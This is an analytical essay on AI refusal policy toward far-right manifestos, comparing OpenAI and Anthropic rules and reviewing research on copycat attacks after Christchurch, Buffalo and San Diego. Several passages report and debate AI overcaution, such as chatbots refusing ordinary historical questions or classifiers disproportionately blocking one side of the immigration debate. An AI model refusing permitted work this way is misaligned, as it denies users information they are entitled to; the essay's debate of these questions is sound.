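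A customer can break a usage policy without the model doing anything wrong. For example, he might ask for an accurate account of the El Paso attack and then send it to a Hispanic family as a threat. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that a model can do little about violations of this kind, because they depend on how people use a text. But if a student asks a vague question and the model answers with a page of uncriticised propaganda, only the model has broken a rule. A company enforces a usage policy by warning or banning people, usually after the event, whereas a refusal prevents the text from being written.

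Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific than OpenAI's. It prohibits using Claude to "incite, facilitate, or promote" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behavior, or to give material support to people or organisations associated with violent extremism. Separately, under disinformation, it prohibits creating, spreading or amplifying "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". The Great Replacement is such a narrative almost by definition. So the polite essay about unnamed elites, which might fall outside two of OpenAI's rules, would violate Anthropic's policy if its author meant it to target immigrants, even without a call to violence. Without the words "meant to", the policy would also forbid a historian to set out the theory in order to refute it.

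These prohibitions do not mention manifestos, and they include no exemption for research on extremism. Anthropic lets researchers in computer security and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards, but it names no equivalent programme for people who study terrorism. It also warns that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy, which means the automatic safeguards stop some requests that the rules allow.

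Anthropic also prohibits customers from using its products to identify content for censorship on behalf of a government, although it allows content moderation. Read literally, these rules would let a social network use Claude to find copies of the Buffalo manifesto but forbid New Zealand's censors to do the same. Anthropic can agree to different terms with particular government customers, so a censor's office might be able to negotiate an exception.

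Anthropic guides the model's own behavior with a constitution, a long statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz, comparing the two companies' Specs, writes that OpenAI sets rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The constitution published in January 2026 has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but extremist propaganda is not on it. For most harmful requests, Claude is supposed to weigh considerations such as how likely and severe the harm is and whether the material is already freely available. Claude can therefore treat a novelist and a recruiter differently, but outsiders have no rule for checking whether a particular refusal was wrong.

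Other companies' usage policies contain similar but shorter rules. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. OpenAI's extremism rule has no exception for artistic work. xAI's January 2025 policy was more general, forbidding users to promote serious harm to human life. Meta's 2024 terms for its Llama 3 models prohibited using them to promote terrorism or violence, but these terms are hard to enforce because Meta cannot monitor how people use open-weight models.

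### The case for refusing by purpose

The best argument for refusing only propaganda is that a model seldom has to vet its users, which people who would refuse the whole subject argue it cannot do. The model declines to write a recruiting leaflet for either a student or someone planning an attack, and it explains the Christchurch attack to both, so neither gains anything by lying about who they are.

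Refusing propaganda and answering the rest works only if students lose little by going without a propaganda leaflet and attackers gain little from an explanation. Most students do lose little, because someone who studies propaganda usually needs real examples, and a model can help analyse these without writing more. The exceptions are people who need new text, mainly novelists and people who build classifiers, and refusal does hinder their work.

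An attacker gains little from an explanation, because it can leave out everything that led New Zealand to ban the Christchurch manifesto. An explanation may also help a mother who asks a model what her son has been reading. She could be one of the relatives who, as Lankford and Madfis noted, prevent attacks by recognising the warning signs. A model that refuses by topic would turn her away to withhold information that an attacker can read in a newspaper.

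Another advantage of this view is that outsiders can argue with it. OpenAI makes this argument for written rules in general, saying that if a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people could not debate which content it should refuse. The complaints above about fiction and translation are possible only because OpenAI wrote down what it meant its models to refuse.

### Inferring purpose from a few lines

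The main weakness of the view is that a model has to infer a text's purpose from the request. The pamphlet is an easy case because the user states its purpose, but many users don't. A monologue for a fictional killer, a persuasive essay on immigration and a summary in the author's own voice can each be innocent or harmful, and the request may be worded the same way in either case. OpenAI concedes that a model "rarely knows" a user's full situation or intent, or what will happen to its output.

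A model has little evidence of a user's intent, as an example in OpenAI's Spec shows. If a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume, the model should refuse. If the user asks only what the volume of such a bomb would be, the model should answer. The arithmetic is identical and in any school textbook, so the refusal withholds nothing useful. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has declared an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. That is a reasonable concern for a company, but the rule catches users who are candid about their purpose, and a user who knows the rule will leave that purpose out. Some attackers are candid, though, as the Christchurch attacker's last forum post shows.

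OpenAI also wants the model never to question a user in order to decide whether to refuse. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should assume the best and comply. The obvious defence of this policy is that an attacker can answer such questions as easily as a teacher can, by lying. A teacher may still volunteer her reasons, but under the limits of October 2026 the model will not reconstruct an attack for her.

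Some parts of a manifesto are also harmless alone. A user could have a model write only the opening grievance, from accurate census figures and a complaint about wages, and then, without the model, add the parts that name an enemy and call for killing. A model that assesses each message separately would have no reason to refuse. OpenAI has described the general problem that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and it has been training ChatGPT to detect such patterns.

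Better inference therefore requires more information about the user. OpenAI uses classifiers, stored memories, staff who review flagged conversations, and software that estimates whether someone is under 18. According to Constantin, it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems fixated on violence. These measures may be worthwhile. But refusal by purpose looked attractive partly because a model would not have to vet users, and in doubtful cases it does require vetting, along with a good deal of monitoring of people who are merely curious.

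Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can decide without investigating the individual, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Nearly everyone who asks why the Buffalo attacker chose a grocery store wants to understand the crime, and the few who don't will learn little they could use. Most people who ask for a stirring new manifesto in his voice may also be harmless, but each would receive a finished piece of propaganda they could post. The method clearly supports answering the first request and refusing the second. A request for a killer's monologue is harder, because the answer depends on how many of the people asking are writing novels, how much damage the others could do with it, and whether they could have got something as good elsewhere.

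## The view that models should refuse very little

Some people think a model should refuse only what directly helps someone hurt people, such as choosing a target, planning an attack or threatening an identifiable person, and write anything else on request. They don't think it should have to guess how many of the people requesting a killer's monologue are novelists. One version of this view uses American law as the standard, so that a model may help write any text a person may legally publish. Applied strictly, this standard would allow manifesto-style text, since a manifesto addressed to strangers rarely meets the *Brandenburg* test for incitement.

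Few people defend the strict version of this view in print. Most of the arguments for it come from people defending a milder version, and OpenAI has made several of them while keeping its rule against extremist propaganda. Whether each argument supports the strict version therefore matters as much as whether it is sound.

### Intellectual freedom

When OpenAI announced its February 2025 Spec, it wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Its example of such harm was carrying out acts of terrorism, which is conduct rather than an idea. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* quotes the Spec's warning that a model's habit of avoiding or censoring topics could, "if repeated at scale", drive some viewpoints out of public life.

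When a popular model won't discuss the Great Replacement, it gives the same refusal to everyone who asks, and many of them will not look further. That makes its refusal more serious than a librarian's, which affects only the people at her desk, who can try another library. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, made a similar point in TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*. He backed OpenAI's move towards "more speech" because such decisions matter more as people come to rely on models to learn about the world.

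In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI goes further and calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours whatever account already prevails. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI marks as wrong both a flat refusal and a pleasant paragraph about the square's cultural importance that leaves out the massacre.

Such caution made older models less informative. In 2024 contributors to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, asked ChatGPT and Gemini about the comedian Lenny Bruce, whom New York convicted of obscenity and pardoned long after his death. Both called him groundbreaking, then refused to give examples of how he had pushed the boundaries of free speech. A reader could not have judged from this whether Bruce deserved the conviction or the pardon. Similarly, someone who learns only that the Great Replacement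 is false and dangerous cannot check either claim. That year almost every AI company also stopped its chatbot from answering questions about the American presidential election, a decision that, according to TechCrunch, people widely considered responsible at the time.

OpenAI has since moved away from refusals of this kind. In March 2025 Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behavior, explained why the company was relaxing its image-generation rules, saying that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create (quoted in Willison 2025). OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the aim as helping people to "make up their own minds".

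Most of this supports answering questions, which refusal by purpose already allows. People can make up their minds about the Great Replacement without having a model write a new manifesto. OpenAI's commitment that no topic is off limits is also weaker than it sounds. It is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so a business that builds on the model can tell it to avoid the subject. Neither businesses nor users can override the rule against extremist agendas.

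Legal scholars give users a stronger claim, but only against governments. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should protect what models write, mainly because of the rights of the people who use them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) adds that a developer's choice of training data and guardrails is itself protected editorial judgment. If both are right, Congress could not ban models from echoing the manifestos or force a company to allow it. A company ought then to weigh a user's interest in hearing an idea, but the user has no right to the company's help in expressing it.

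Other critics complain that OpenAI has not lived up to its own principle. In Reason's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions*, a commentator called the Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and cited its rules on extremism and hate. The criticism is accurate, because these rules let a model write a condemnation of the Christchurch attacker but not a tribute to him. American courts are especially hostile to viewpoint-based restrictions when a government imposes them. Such restrictions are much less damning in a company, since nearly every newspaper also refuses to print praise of mass murderers.

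One of OpenAI's own examples is a harder problem for it. A user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI wants the model to write it, and marks a reply as wrong if it declines because his regime killed millions. If millions of deaths do not justify refusing to argue for Stalin, 84 deaths can hardly justify refusing to argue for the Great Replacement.

The approved reply, however, defends only things like Stalin's industrialisation, and it opens by mentioning the purges, the forced collectivisation and the labour camps. Defending the purges would presumably break the rule on extremism. The nearest equivalent for the manifestos would be an essay that argues for lower immigration and also mentions the killings three men carried out in the name of that cause. The example therefore supports letting models argue for very unpopular positions, but not letting them praise the killings.

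### Ideas that killers happened to share

Supporters of narrow refusal conclude that a model should not refuse to argue for an idea merely because a terrorist cited it. A killer's belief in an idea is no evidence against it. Whether the white share of a population is falling, for example, depends on births, deaths and migration, not on what the Christchurch attacker wrote. Nor do his crimes make peaceful people who share the idea responsible for them, such as someone who argues for less immigration at a public meeting.

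The manifestos' other complaints are a good test of this argument. Stott's *What do far-right terrorists actually believe?* describes the texts from Christchurch, Poway and El Paso, which he analysed with Rakib Ehsan for the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank. Stott counts 12 uses each of "corporations" and "jobs" in the El Paso attacker's 2,356 words, and 11 mentions of Hispanics. He finds support for environmentalism in all three texts. The Christchurch attacker wanted higher minimum wages and stronger unions, and named China as the country closest to his own views.

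Killers have argued for the minimum wage, opposed deforestation and praised the Chinese government, yet nobody proposes that models should stop writing essays that do the same. A killer's endorsement is therefore not enough to justify refusing, and anyone who defends refusal needs a better reason.

Some of these ideas formed part of the case for murder and others did not. The Christchurch attacker's argument for shooting worshippers depended on the claim that Muslims are an invading army, which was his only reason to go to a mosque. It would have been just as strong without the minimum wage. His environmental complaints led to violence only because he blamed the damage on the growth of non-white populations. Stott's word counts don't show otherwise, because how often an idea appears is a poor guide to its role in an argument. The El Paso attacker wrote about corporations partly because he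 thought they were behind the "invasion".

As stated, though, this reply would also apply to claims that nobody wants to suppress. Osama bin Laden justified killing Americans partly by the presence of American troops in Saudi Arabia. His argument depended on grievances of that kind, yet a model should obviously write an essay against stationing troops abroad. Bin Laden also needed a reason why office workers should die for their government's policy, so he claimed that Americans who vote and pay taxes share the guilt. The claim about invaders has the same function in the three manifestos, because it implies that people who are shopping or praying are combatants.

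The demographic claim is like the complaint about troops. The attackers relied on it, but it doesn't identify anyone to attack, and a model should be willing to argue for it where the figures support it. The claim about invaders and the call to violence are directly tied to the killings, unlike demography or the minimum wage.

The claim of a deliberate plot is harder to classify. When the supposed plotters are Jews, it gives believers people to attack, as it did at Poway. When they are unnamed elites, it mainly implies that voting is useless. Either version brings a reader closer to violence than a complaint about wages does, although most people who believe it never harm anyone. Supporters of narrow refusal can fairly say that the claim is false and that a model does more good by explaining why than by declining to talk. That is a good reason to answer questions about the supposed plot,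 but a weaker reason to write a persuasive essay asserting it, because a user who requests one has asked the model to leave the correction out.

### Political neutrality

Immigration is also a subject of ordinary political dispute, and a model that refuses requests because they use the manifestos' vocabulary will mostly refuse one side. The white-nationalist texts used to train a classifier will contain "invasion", "replacement" and "birth rates" many times. People who want less immigration use these words more than people who want more of it, so the classifier's mistakes will mainly affect them, even if the developer didn't intend that.

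An average error rate can hide political bias in refusals. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly blocks 2 in every 100 essays arguing for lower immigration and 1 in every 1,000 arguing for higher immigration. If users request equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is only about 1 per cent, but the classifier wrongly blocks essays for lower immigration twenty times as often.

Under OpenAI's rules, models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks, and a business may set up a model to argue against affirmative action. According to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), the October 2026 revision keeps objectivity as a strong default but still lets users and developers explicitly request a particular viewpoint. In the 2025 Spec's example of fairness, the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same score whether the student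 is called Mike or Maria. A tester could check for bias in a similar way by requesting matching essays for halving and for doubling immigration, and counting the refusals.

Stott gives another reason to worry about one-sided silence. He calls the Great Replacement a flawed theory, but thinks it attracts people because it seems to explain changes that mainstream politicians avoid discussing. He asks how many of them told voters in the 1980s or 1990s that white British people would make up less than 45 per cent of London's population within a generation. If he is right, a model that avoids the subject leaves it to conspiracy theorists. This is plausible, but Stott offers no evidence that franker discussion would have reduced belief in the theory, and constant talk of demographic change might equally well have spread it.

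The United States government has acted on a related complaint, but only for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, under which federal agencies may buy language models only if they meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) says the second bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, and notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. The American Bazaar reports an exception for views that the user explicitly requests, and penalties for contractors who don't comply. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work.

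One of the order's examples of bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. By the same reasoning, a model that wrote essays for open borders but refused to write them for closed borders would be hard to reconcile with the order. Refusing to praise the El Paso attacker would be consistent with it, since condemning him is not a partisan judgment. The exception for requested views allows a developer's model to write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one, but doesn't require it to write whatever the user wants.

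Critics reply that the order is itself partisan. In the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), Trump singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as "one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what it would mean in practice for a company to be free of such "dogmas". A critic in The American Bazaar complains that the leading labs are "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". TechFreedom, writing about regulation generally, warns both conservatives and liberals against letting a government run by their opponents dictate what AI can say.

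These objections to the order support the case for narrow refusal. The next administration can press a company to change any rule it has about political speech, so a company that refuses only to help with violence has much less to renegotiate after an election.

Still, a neutral rule can have unequal effects without being biased. A ban on praising terrorists will fall mostly on Islamists while Islamic State is recruiting, and mostly on white nationalists in the months after an attack like the one in Buffalo. The neutrality argument does succeed against refusing an essay on border policy because it shares some words with a manifesto. That gives models a reason to distinguish such essays from propaganda, but no reason to write the propaganda.

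### Refusals that stop nobody

Supporters of narrow refusal also argue that refusing is futile. The manifestos remain online despite the bans, and a user who is refused can switch to an open-weight model that won't refuse. Someone determined to produce propaganda will switch, but a student or reporter may give up, in which case refusals mainly stop people who were never dangerous.

This argument is in tension with the one from intellectual freedom. If other sources are so easy to use that refusing can't stop a propagandist, it is hard to see how refusing could shut a viewpoint out of public life. Both arguments can be right only if the alternatives are good enough for a determined person but too much trouble for a casual one, which is quite likely. But then refusals will also stop casual propagandists, who might post a manifesto-style text if a model wrote it in ten seconds but won't install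 software to get one. The number of such people is unknown, and it matters more than whether the most determined can get around a refusal.

A company may also decline to write such a text even if its refusal prevents nothing. A printer might turn away a leaflet calling for murder even though he knows the shop next door will print it, because he doesn't want to be the one who printed it. A company can reasonably feel the same about its model. This doesn't justify refusing to explain the Buffalo attack, since explaining it accurately doesn't make anyone complicit in it.

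### The facts that divide the three views

Some of the disagreement is about values. Evidence would not change the minds of people who think adults are entitled to any text they like, or of people who think a company must never write incitement, whatever the consequences. Most people hold neither position, and for them the right policy depends on three questions of fact.

People who hold this view would need to know whether manifestos cause attacks or only accompany them. If attackers like the one in Buffalo would have killed people without reading the Christchurch text, keeping such texts from readers saves nobody. But suppressing a manifesto could be worth considerable inconvenience to everyone else if it leads even a few readers to kill.

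They would also need to know what a model adds to the texts and tools that already exist. Refusing to imitate a manifesto prevents attacks only if such texts help to cause them and people who want an imitation couldn't get an equally good one elsewhere. If either condition fails, the refusals do some harm and save no lives.

Finally, the choice of policy depends partly on how well models can tell propaganda from analysis. If models do this badly, people at one extreme may want them to refuse the whole subject so that no propaganda gets through, while people at the other may want them to refuse almost nothing so that no history lesson is blocked. Refusal by purpose depends most on this ability, because it requires a model to make the distinction every time. If models can do so reliably, supporters of wide refusal no longer need to give up explanations of the attacks, and supporters of narrow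 refusal can no longer object that refusing to write a manifesto also silences people who want a stricter border.

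## Whether manifestos help to cause further attacks

Far-right attackers clearly read one another. Since 2019, several have praised the Christchurch attacker and borrowed his format, and one copied most of the Christchurch manifesto into his own. It is much harder to show that reading it caused any of them to attack, because people who already want to kill have good reason to study earlier attackers.

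### From Norway to Halle

In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (2022), Kupper, Christensen and colleagues compared what ten far-right attackers wrote and broadcast between 2011 and 2022. The team of linguists and psychologists looked at manifestos, internet forum announcements, livestreams, and the names some of the men had written on their weapons.

The Christchurch attacker drew most on the Norwegian attacker of 2011. His manifesto names the Norwegian three times and, like the Norwegian's, includes a long interview with himself, though it copies none of the Norwegian's 73 questions word for word. New Zealand's Royal Commission found that his preparations were consistent with practical advice in the Norwegian's text. A manifesto can therefore help a reader who has already decided to attack prepare for it, whether or not it persuades anyone.

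Six weeks after Christchurch, a 19-year-old killed a woman at a synagogue in Poway, California. His manifesto named the Christchurch attacker eleven times, called him a catalyst and copied two of his questions word for word. But he told the users of his forum that he had been reading the forum for a year and a half. *San Diego Mosque Shooting Marks a Deadly First in the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that he had set fire to a mosque in nearby Escondido that March and left graffiti about Christchurch. He could have had the Christchurch manifesto for little more than two weeks before the fire. It is unlikely to have given him his beliefs in that time, but the text or the attack could well have persuaded him to act on them.

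The El Paso attacker opened his manifesto by declaring general support for the Christchurch attacker and his text. He also wrote that Hispanic people had not been his target until he read it. If this is true, the Christchurch text influenced whom he killed, but he might still have killed other people if he had not read it.

The best evidence for the effect of the text itself comes from Norway. On 10 August 2019 a man in Bærum murdered his stepsister because of her Chinese origin, then attacked a mosque and injured two people. He had watched the recording of the Christchurch attack, but according to Kupper and colleagues he decided to act only after reading the attacker's manifesto, eight days before his own attack. This suggests that the manifesto influenced him in a way the video had not. The El Paso attack may also have influenced him, since by this account it took place the day after he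 read the manifesto, and his own announcement also mentioned the El Paso attacker.

In October 2019 a German failed to break into a synagogue in Halle and killed two people nearby. He had thanked the Christchurch attacker in a self-interview that he decided not to publish. In 2021 a 15-year-old who stabbed a teacher in Eslöv, Sweden, left a note in memory of the Norwegian and Christchurch attackers. He believed in the Great Replacement although he was not white. He had also copied the opening words of the Halle attacker's livestream onto his bedroom wall, so the borrowing extended beyond manifestos.

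### How much the Buffalo attacker copied

The Buffalo attacker borrowed far more than any of these men did. Kupper and colleagues found that 49 of the 67 questions in his self-interview match the Christchurch text exactly and another 17 have only small edits. In places he replaced Muslims with Black people and New Zealand with the United States.

Published estimates of how much the Buffalo attacker copied overall seem to contradict each other, mainly because they are percentages of different things. *Striking Similarities*, a report by ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism, compares the complete texts. It reports that 23 per cent of the Buffalo manifesto matches the Christchurch manifesto word for word, and that the matching passages make up 63 per cent of the Christchurch manifesto. The Buffalo text has about 47,000 words and the Christchurch text about 17,000, so both percentages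 come to nearly 11,000 words.

Peterka-Benton and Benton (2023), in *Online Radicalization Case Study of a Mass Shooting*, got a much higher figure by leaving out the long section on weapons and equipment. They ran the ideological sections through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, which traced 56 per cent of the wording to the Christchurch manifesto and another 26 per cent to other online sources. In total, at least 82 per cent was copied.

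The two results are compatible. If 11,000 copied words are 56 per cent of the ideological sections, those sections contain a little under 20,000 words, or about two fifths of the document. That is close to their share of its pages, roughly 80 of 180. The Daily Beast reports a similar third count by the Khalifa Ihler Institute, a human rights group, which found about 28 per cent of the whole document plagiarised, but about 57 per cent of the sections on motive.

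Other writers have misstated what the percentages measure. *The Ripple of Radical Justifications*, a paper on the Buffalo manifesto and a later one from Bratislava, treats the figure of about 57 per cent as a share of the whole Buffalo text. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, says "the large majority" of the 180 pages was copied from the Christchurch manifesto, but none of the counts supports this.

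It is unclear what the copying proves. In NPR's *Parts of the Buffalo shooter's alleged screed were copied from other sources* (2022), Kriner, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre, objects to calling it plagiarism and describes it as "the transference of ideas from one violent actor to another". Peterka-Benton and Benton are more cautious, and allow that the attacker may have assembled the document haphazardly from whatever was easy to find. Someone who had already decided to kill people and wanted a manifesto could edit an existing one to save work.

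His diary is better evidence of influence than the pages he copied. According to Kupper and colleagues, he wrote in it that he had first planned to attack on 15 March, the anniversary of Christchurch. So the earlier attack influenced his planning as well as what he published. The diary does not show whether the Christchurch manifesto influenced him more than the killings did.

### San Diego

On 18 May 2026, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego. They killed three men and then themselves, according to Johnson (2026) in the Associated Press report *Attack at a California Islamic center*. One of the victims was the security guard, Amin Abdullah, who exchanged fire with the attackers and began a lockdown that helped protect 140 children.

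The attackers left a 74-page document, the same length as the Christchurch manifesto, and called themselves the "sons" of its author. GPAHE's *San Diego Islamic Center Attackers' Manifesto Filled With Anti-Muslim Bigotry*, an analysis by an American advocacy group, finds that both cited the Christchurch text as central to their radicalisation. One told readers it was the most important thing to read. The pair also named the Buffalo, Poway, El Paso and Halle attackers as inspirations. Montclair State University's *San Diego Mosque Shooters' Manifesto Includes 38 References to Mass Shooters* reports that the text most resembles the Buffalo manifesto in form. The two teenagers were thus imitating the Buffalo attacker, who had imitated the Christchurch attacker, who had imitated the Norwegian.

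The San Diego attackers had many other possible influences, so this is weaker evidence that manifestos cause attacks than it looks. GPAHE describes praise in their document for men who had murdered women, for the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, and for the Terrorgram Collective, a network that produced propaganda on the messaging app Telegram. One attacker wrote about mental health problems and rejection by women, according to Johnson. The Tyee (2026) reports that a mother had told police her son was missing and suicidal and had taken guns from her home. The Washington Examiner's *San Diego mosque shooting suspects' alleged manifesto praises other religious-inspired shootings* (2026) cites officials who said the two met online and later in person. The ten men in the study by Kupper and colleagues attacked alone, but the San Diego attackers had each other, and that partnership may have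 done more to keep them committed than anything they read.

Public knowledge of the case is also incomplete. In the days after the attack, the FBI confirmed that it was examining a manifesto but did not verify the one circulating online, according to the Los Angeles Times. Miller (2026), in *Teen who livestreamed California mosque shooting charged with murder*, reports that in September prosecutors charged a 17-year-old girl with murder, accusing her of livestreaming the attack and circulating the attackers' writings. Hargrove (2026), in *Seeking answers to the inexplicable*, reports that the victims' families were still trying to obtain police records in December, when they sued the neighbouring city of Chula Vista. Until more evidence comes out, any account of why the teenagers attacked must rely heavily on what they chose to write.

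### What the official inquiries found

New Zealand's Royal Commission interviewed the Christchurch attacker in prison and examined his life in detail. It described racist views that went back to childhood, unsupervised use of the internet, few close relationships, and an inheritance that let him travel for years without working. He told the Commission that he had not often commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration. The manifesto of the 2011 Norway attacker mattered to the Christchurch attacker's preparations, but the Commission did not find that it, or any other single text, had radicalised him.

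New York's Attorney General investigated the Buffalo attack and concluded in October 2022 that fringe platforms such as the message board 4chan had radicalised the attacker. Her report called his manifesto "a pastiche of different racist theories and memes", according to ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*. By his own account, his path to violence began when he saw a short clip of the Christchurch attack on 4chan, and he read the Christchurch manifesto later. This is roughly the reverse of the Bærum case, in which the video alone had not been enough.

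The images he used also point to the forum. Peterka-Benton and Benton traced 62 pictures from the ideological part of his manifesto and found all but three on sites he said he visited, including 43 on 4chan. Even if he had never opened the Christchurch manifesto, he would still have spent his days among people who believed much of what was in it.

Both inquiries describe men who absorbed racist ideas from many sources over months or years, and for whom a predecessor's writing was one influence among several. Neither describes a person with ordinary opinions who became a killer after reading a manifesto. These accounts rely partly on what the attackers said about themselves.

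### Statistical studies of contagion

Researchers have also looked for imitation in the dates of mass killings. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted American data with a model in which each killing temporarily raises the chance of another. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms leads on average to at least 0.3 more, and that the effect lasts about 13 days. They found no such effect for shootings in which at least three people were shot but not necessarily killed, and suggested that these get too little national news coverage to inspire imitators.

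Lankford, who argues that the media should not name killers, has challenged this result. In *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018), he and Tomek examined killings from the same years and concluded that the apparent clusters could be due to chance. Mass killings are rare enough that a few happening close together by coincidence can look like a pattern.

Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, used a cleverer design to try to isolate the effect of news coverage. Disasters abroad push American shootings off the evening news, so if coverage causes shootings, fewer should follow when a disaster takes up the airtime. They found this, and estimated that coverage on one network's evening programme could account for more than half the mass shootings in their sample, a surprisingly large effect. The estimate assumes that a foreign disaster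 affects American shootings only through the news.

None of these studies measures the effect of a manifesto. Most of the killings they count were not ideological, and most of the killers published nothing. The studies also look for effects that last a couple of weeks, but the Buffalo attack came three years after Christchurch and the San Diego attack came seven years after it. Kupper and colleagues distinguish contagion, a short burst of imitation after a much-publicised attack, from the copycat effect, in which people imitate a particular attacker for months or years. Lankford and Tomek's result does not rule out a copycat effect, which is the kind of effect the manifestos might have.

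There is plenty of evidence that people imitate attacks long afterwards. Kupper and colleagues cite the journalist Mark Follman's count of more than 100 people who imitated the 1999 Columbine school shooting or planned to. But the Columbine killers published no manifesto with their attack, so the Christchurch attack might also have attracted imitators without its manifesto.

### Belief in replacement and willingness to use violence

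A manifesto could also cause violence indirectly, by spreading the Great Replacement to people who then become more willing to support attacks. GNET's *The Role of Violent Conspiratorial Narratives* (2022) notes that some scholars think conspiracy theories have a "radicalisation multiplier" effect. On this view, an explanation of the world that is immune to evidence makes extremists more likely to act immediately, which may sometimes lead to violence.

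*The "Great Replacement" Conspiracy* (Obaidi, Kunst and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this idea with two surveys and an experiment in Denmark and Norway. People who believed their group was being replaced were more hostile to Muslims, more supportive of persecuting them and, by their own account, more willing to use violence. A sense that Muslims threatened their culture explained much of the connection. The surveys can't show whether the belief or the hostility came first, since people who already dislike Muslims may find the theory appealing. What people tell researchers about their willingness to use violence is also a poor guide to whether they will use it.

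*Is There a Language of Terrorists?* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2025) compares fifteen manifestos of varying extremism for signs of "identity fusion", a feeling of oneness with a group that can motivate people to fight and die for it. It identifies fusion combined with talk of an existential threat, approval of violence and dehumanising language as a warning sign. This may help investigators judge which writers are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about how manifestos affect their readers.

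The poll in which nearly a third of Americans accepted at least some of the theory implies tens of millions of people, yet very few people have killed for it. Any link between belief and violence, even a strong one, has to be compatible with that difference. Belief in replacement may be close to necessary for an attack of this kind, but it is far from sufficient.

### What the attackers' own accounts are worth

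Most of the evidence for influence comes from attackers' own statements that someone influenced them, and they had reasons to exaggerate. Kupper and colleagues argue that a manifesto signals membership of a movement and lets its author control how people explain the attack. Naming the Christchurch attacker as a hero lets a lonely teenager present himself as part of a movement's history, which sounds better than admitting that he was suicidal or that women had rejected him.

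Some of the statements deserve more weight because the people who made them had less to gain by it. The Halle attacker thanked his predecessor in a document he did not publish. The Bærum attacker told investigators about the manifesto, and police found the Swedish boy's note on his desk. A private or unpublished statement can still be mistaken, since people often do not know why they did something, but it is less likely to have been made for effect.

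Similar wording is weaker evidence of a manifesto's influence than it appears, because the theory circulates so widely that two people can use the same phrases without either having read the other. GPAHE also compares the San Diego manifesto with statements by American politicians and White House social media posts, finds shared language about invasion and incompatible religions, and concludes that mainstream politicians bear some responsibility. Someone who thinks that inference too quick should be equally careful about inferring a manifesto's influence from shared phrases. The Buffalo attacker's copying of 11,000 words from the Christchurch text is stronger evidence, but even that proves only that he read the text and found it useful.

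### Readers who did nothing

All ten people in the study by Kupper and colleagues carried out attacks. Studying only attackers is a sensible way to find out how they borrow from each other, but it leaves out everyone who read the same manifestos and did not become violent. The researchers call for someone to measure the "eyeball-to-violence ratio", which compares the number of people who have seen terrorist material with the number who later used violence. Nobody has a reliable count of either group, and the second should arguably include people whom the police stopped before they could attack.

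An example with invented numbers shows why the missing readers matter. Suppose that 1.8 million people read a manifesto and ten people later carry out similar attacks. Nine of the ten had read it and would not have attacked without it. The manifesto was then decisive for 90 per cent of the imitators, but for only one in every 200,000 readers. Dismissing it as harmless would overlook nine attacks, although anyone who treated reading it as a sign of danger would be wrong about 199,999 of every 200,000 readers.

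Now suppose the manifesto has no effect. The country contains 1,000 people who are already drawn to violence, and 900 of them have read the text because such things interest them. One percent of those who have read it and one percent of those who haven't carry out attacks, so nine attackers have read the manifesto and one hasn't, as before. All nine might praise it and copy its questions. Readers would be more than a thousand times as likely to attack as everyone else in the country, but keeping the text from them would not have prevented any of the attacks.

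The police files and the studies of shared language would look the same in these two countries. A researcher could tell the countries apart only by knowing what people already drawn to violence do when they never see the text. The real world is probably somewhere between the two. If the Bærum attacker's account is true, the manifesto moved him to act. Nothing comparable is known about most of the other attackers.

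### Separating the text from everything around it

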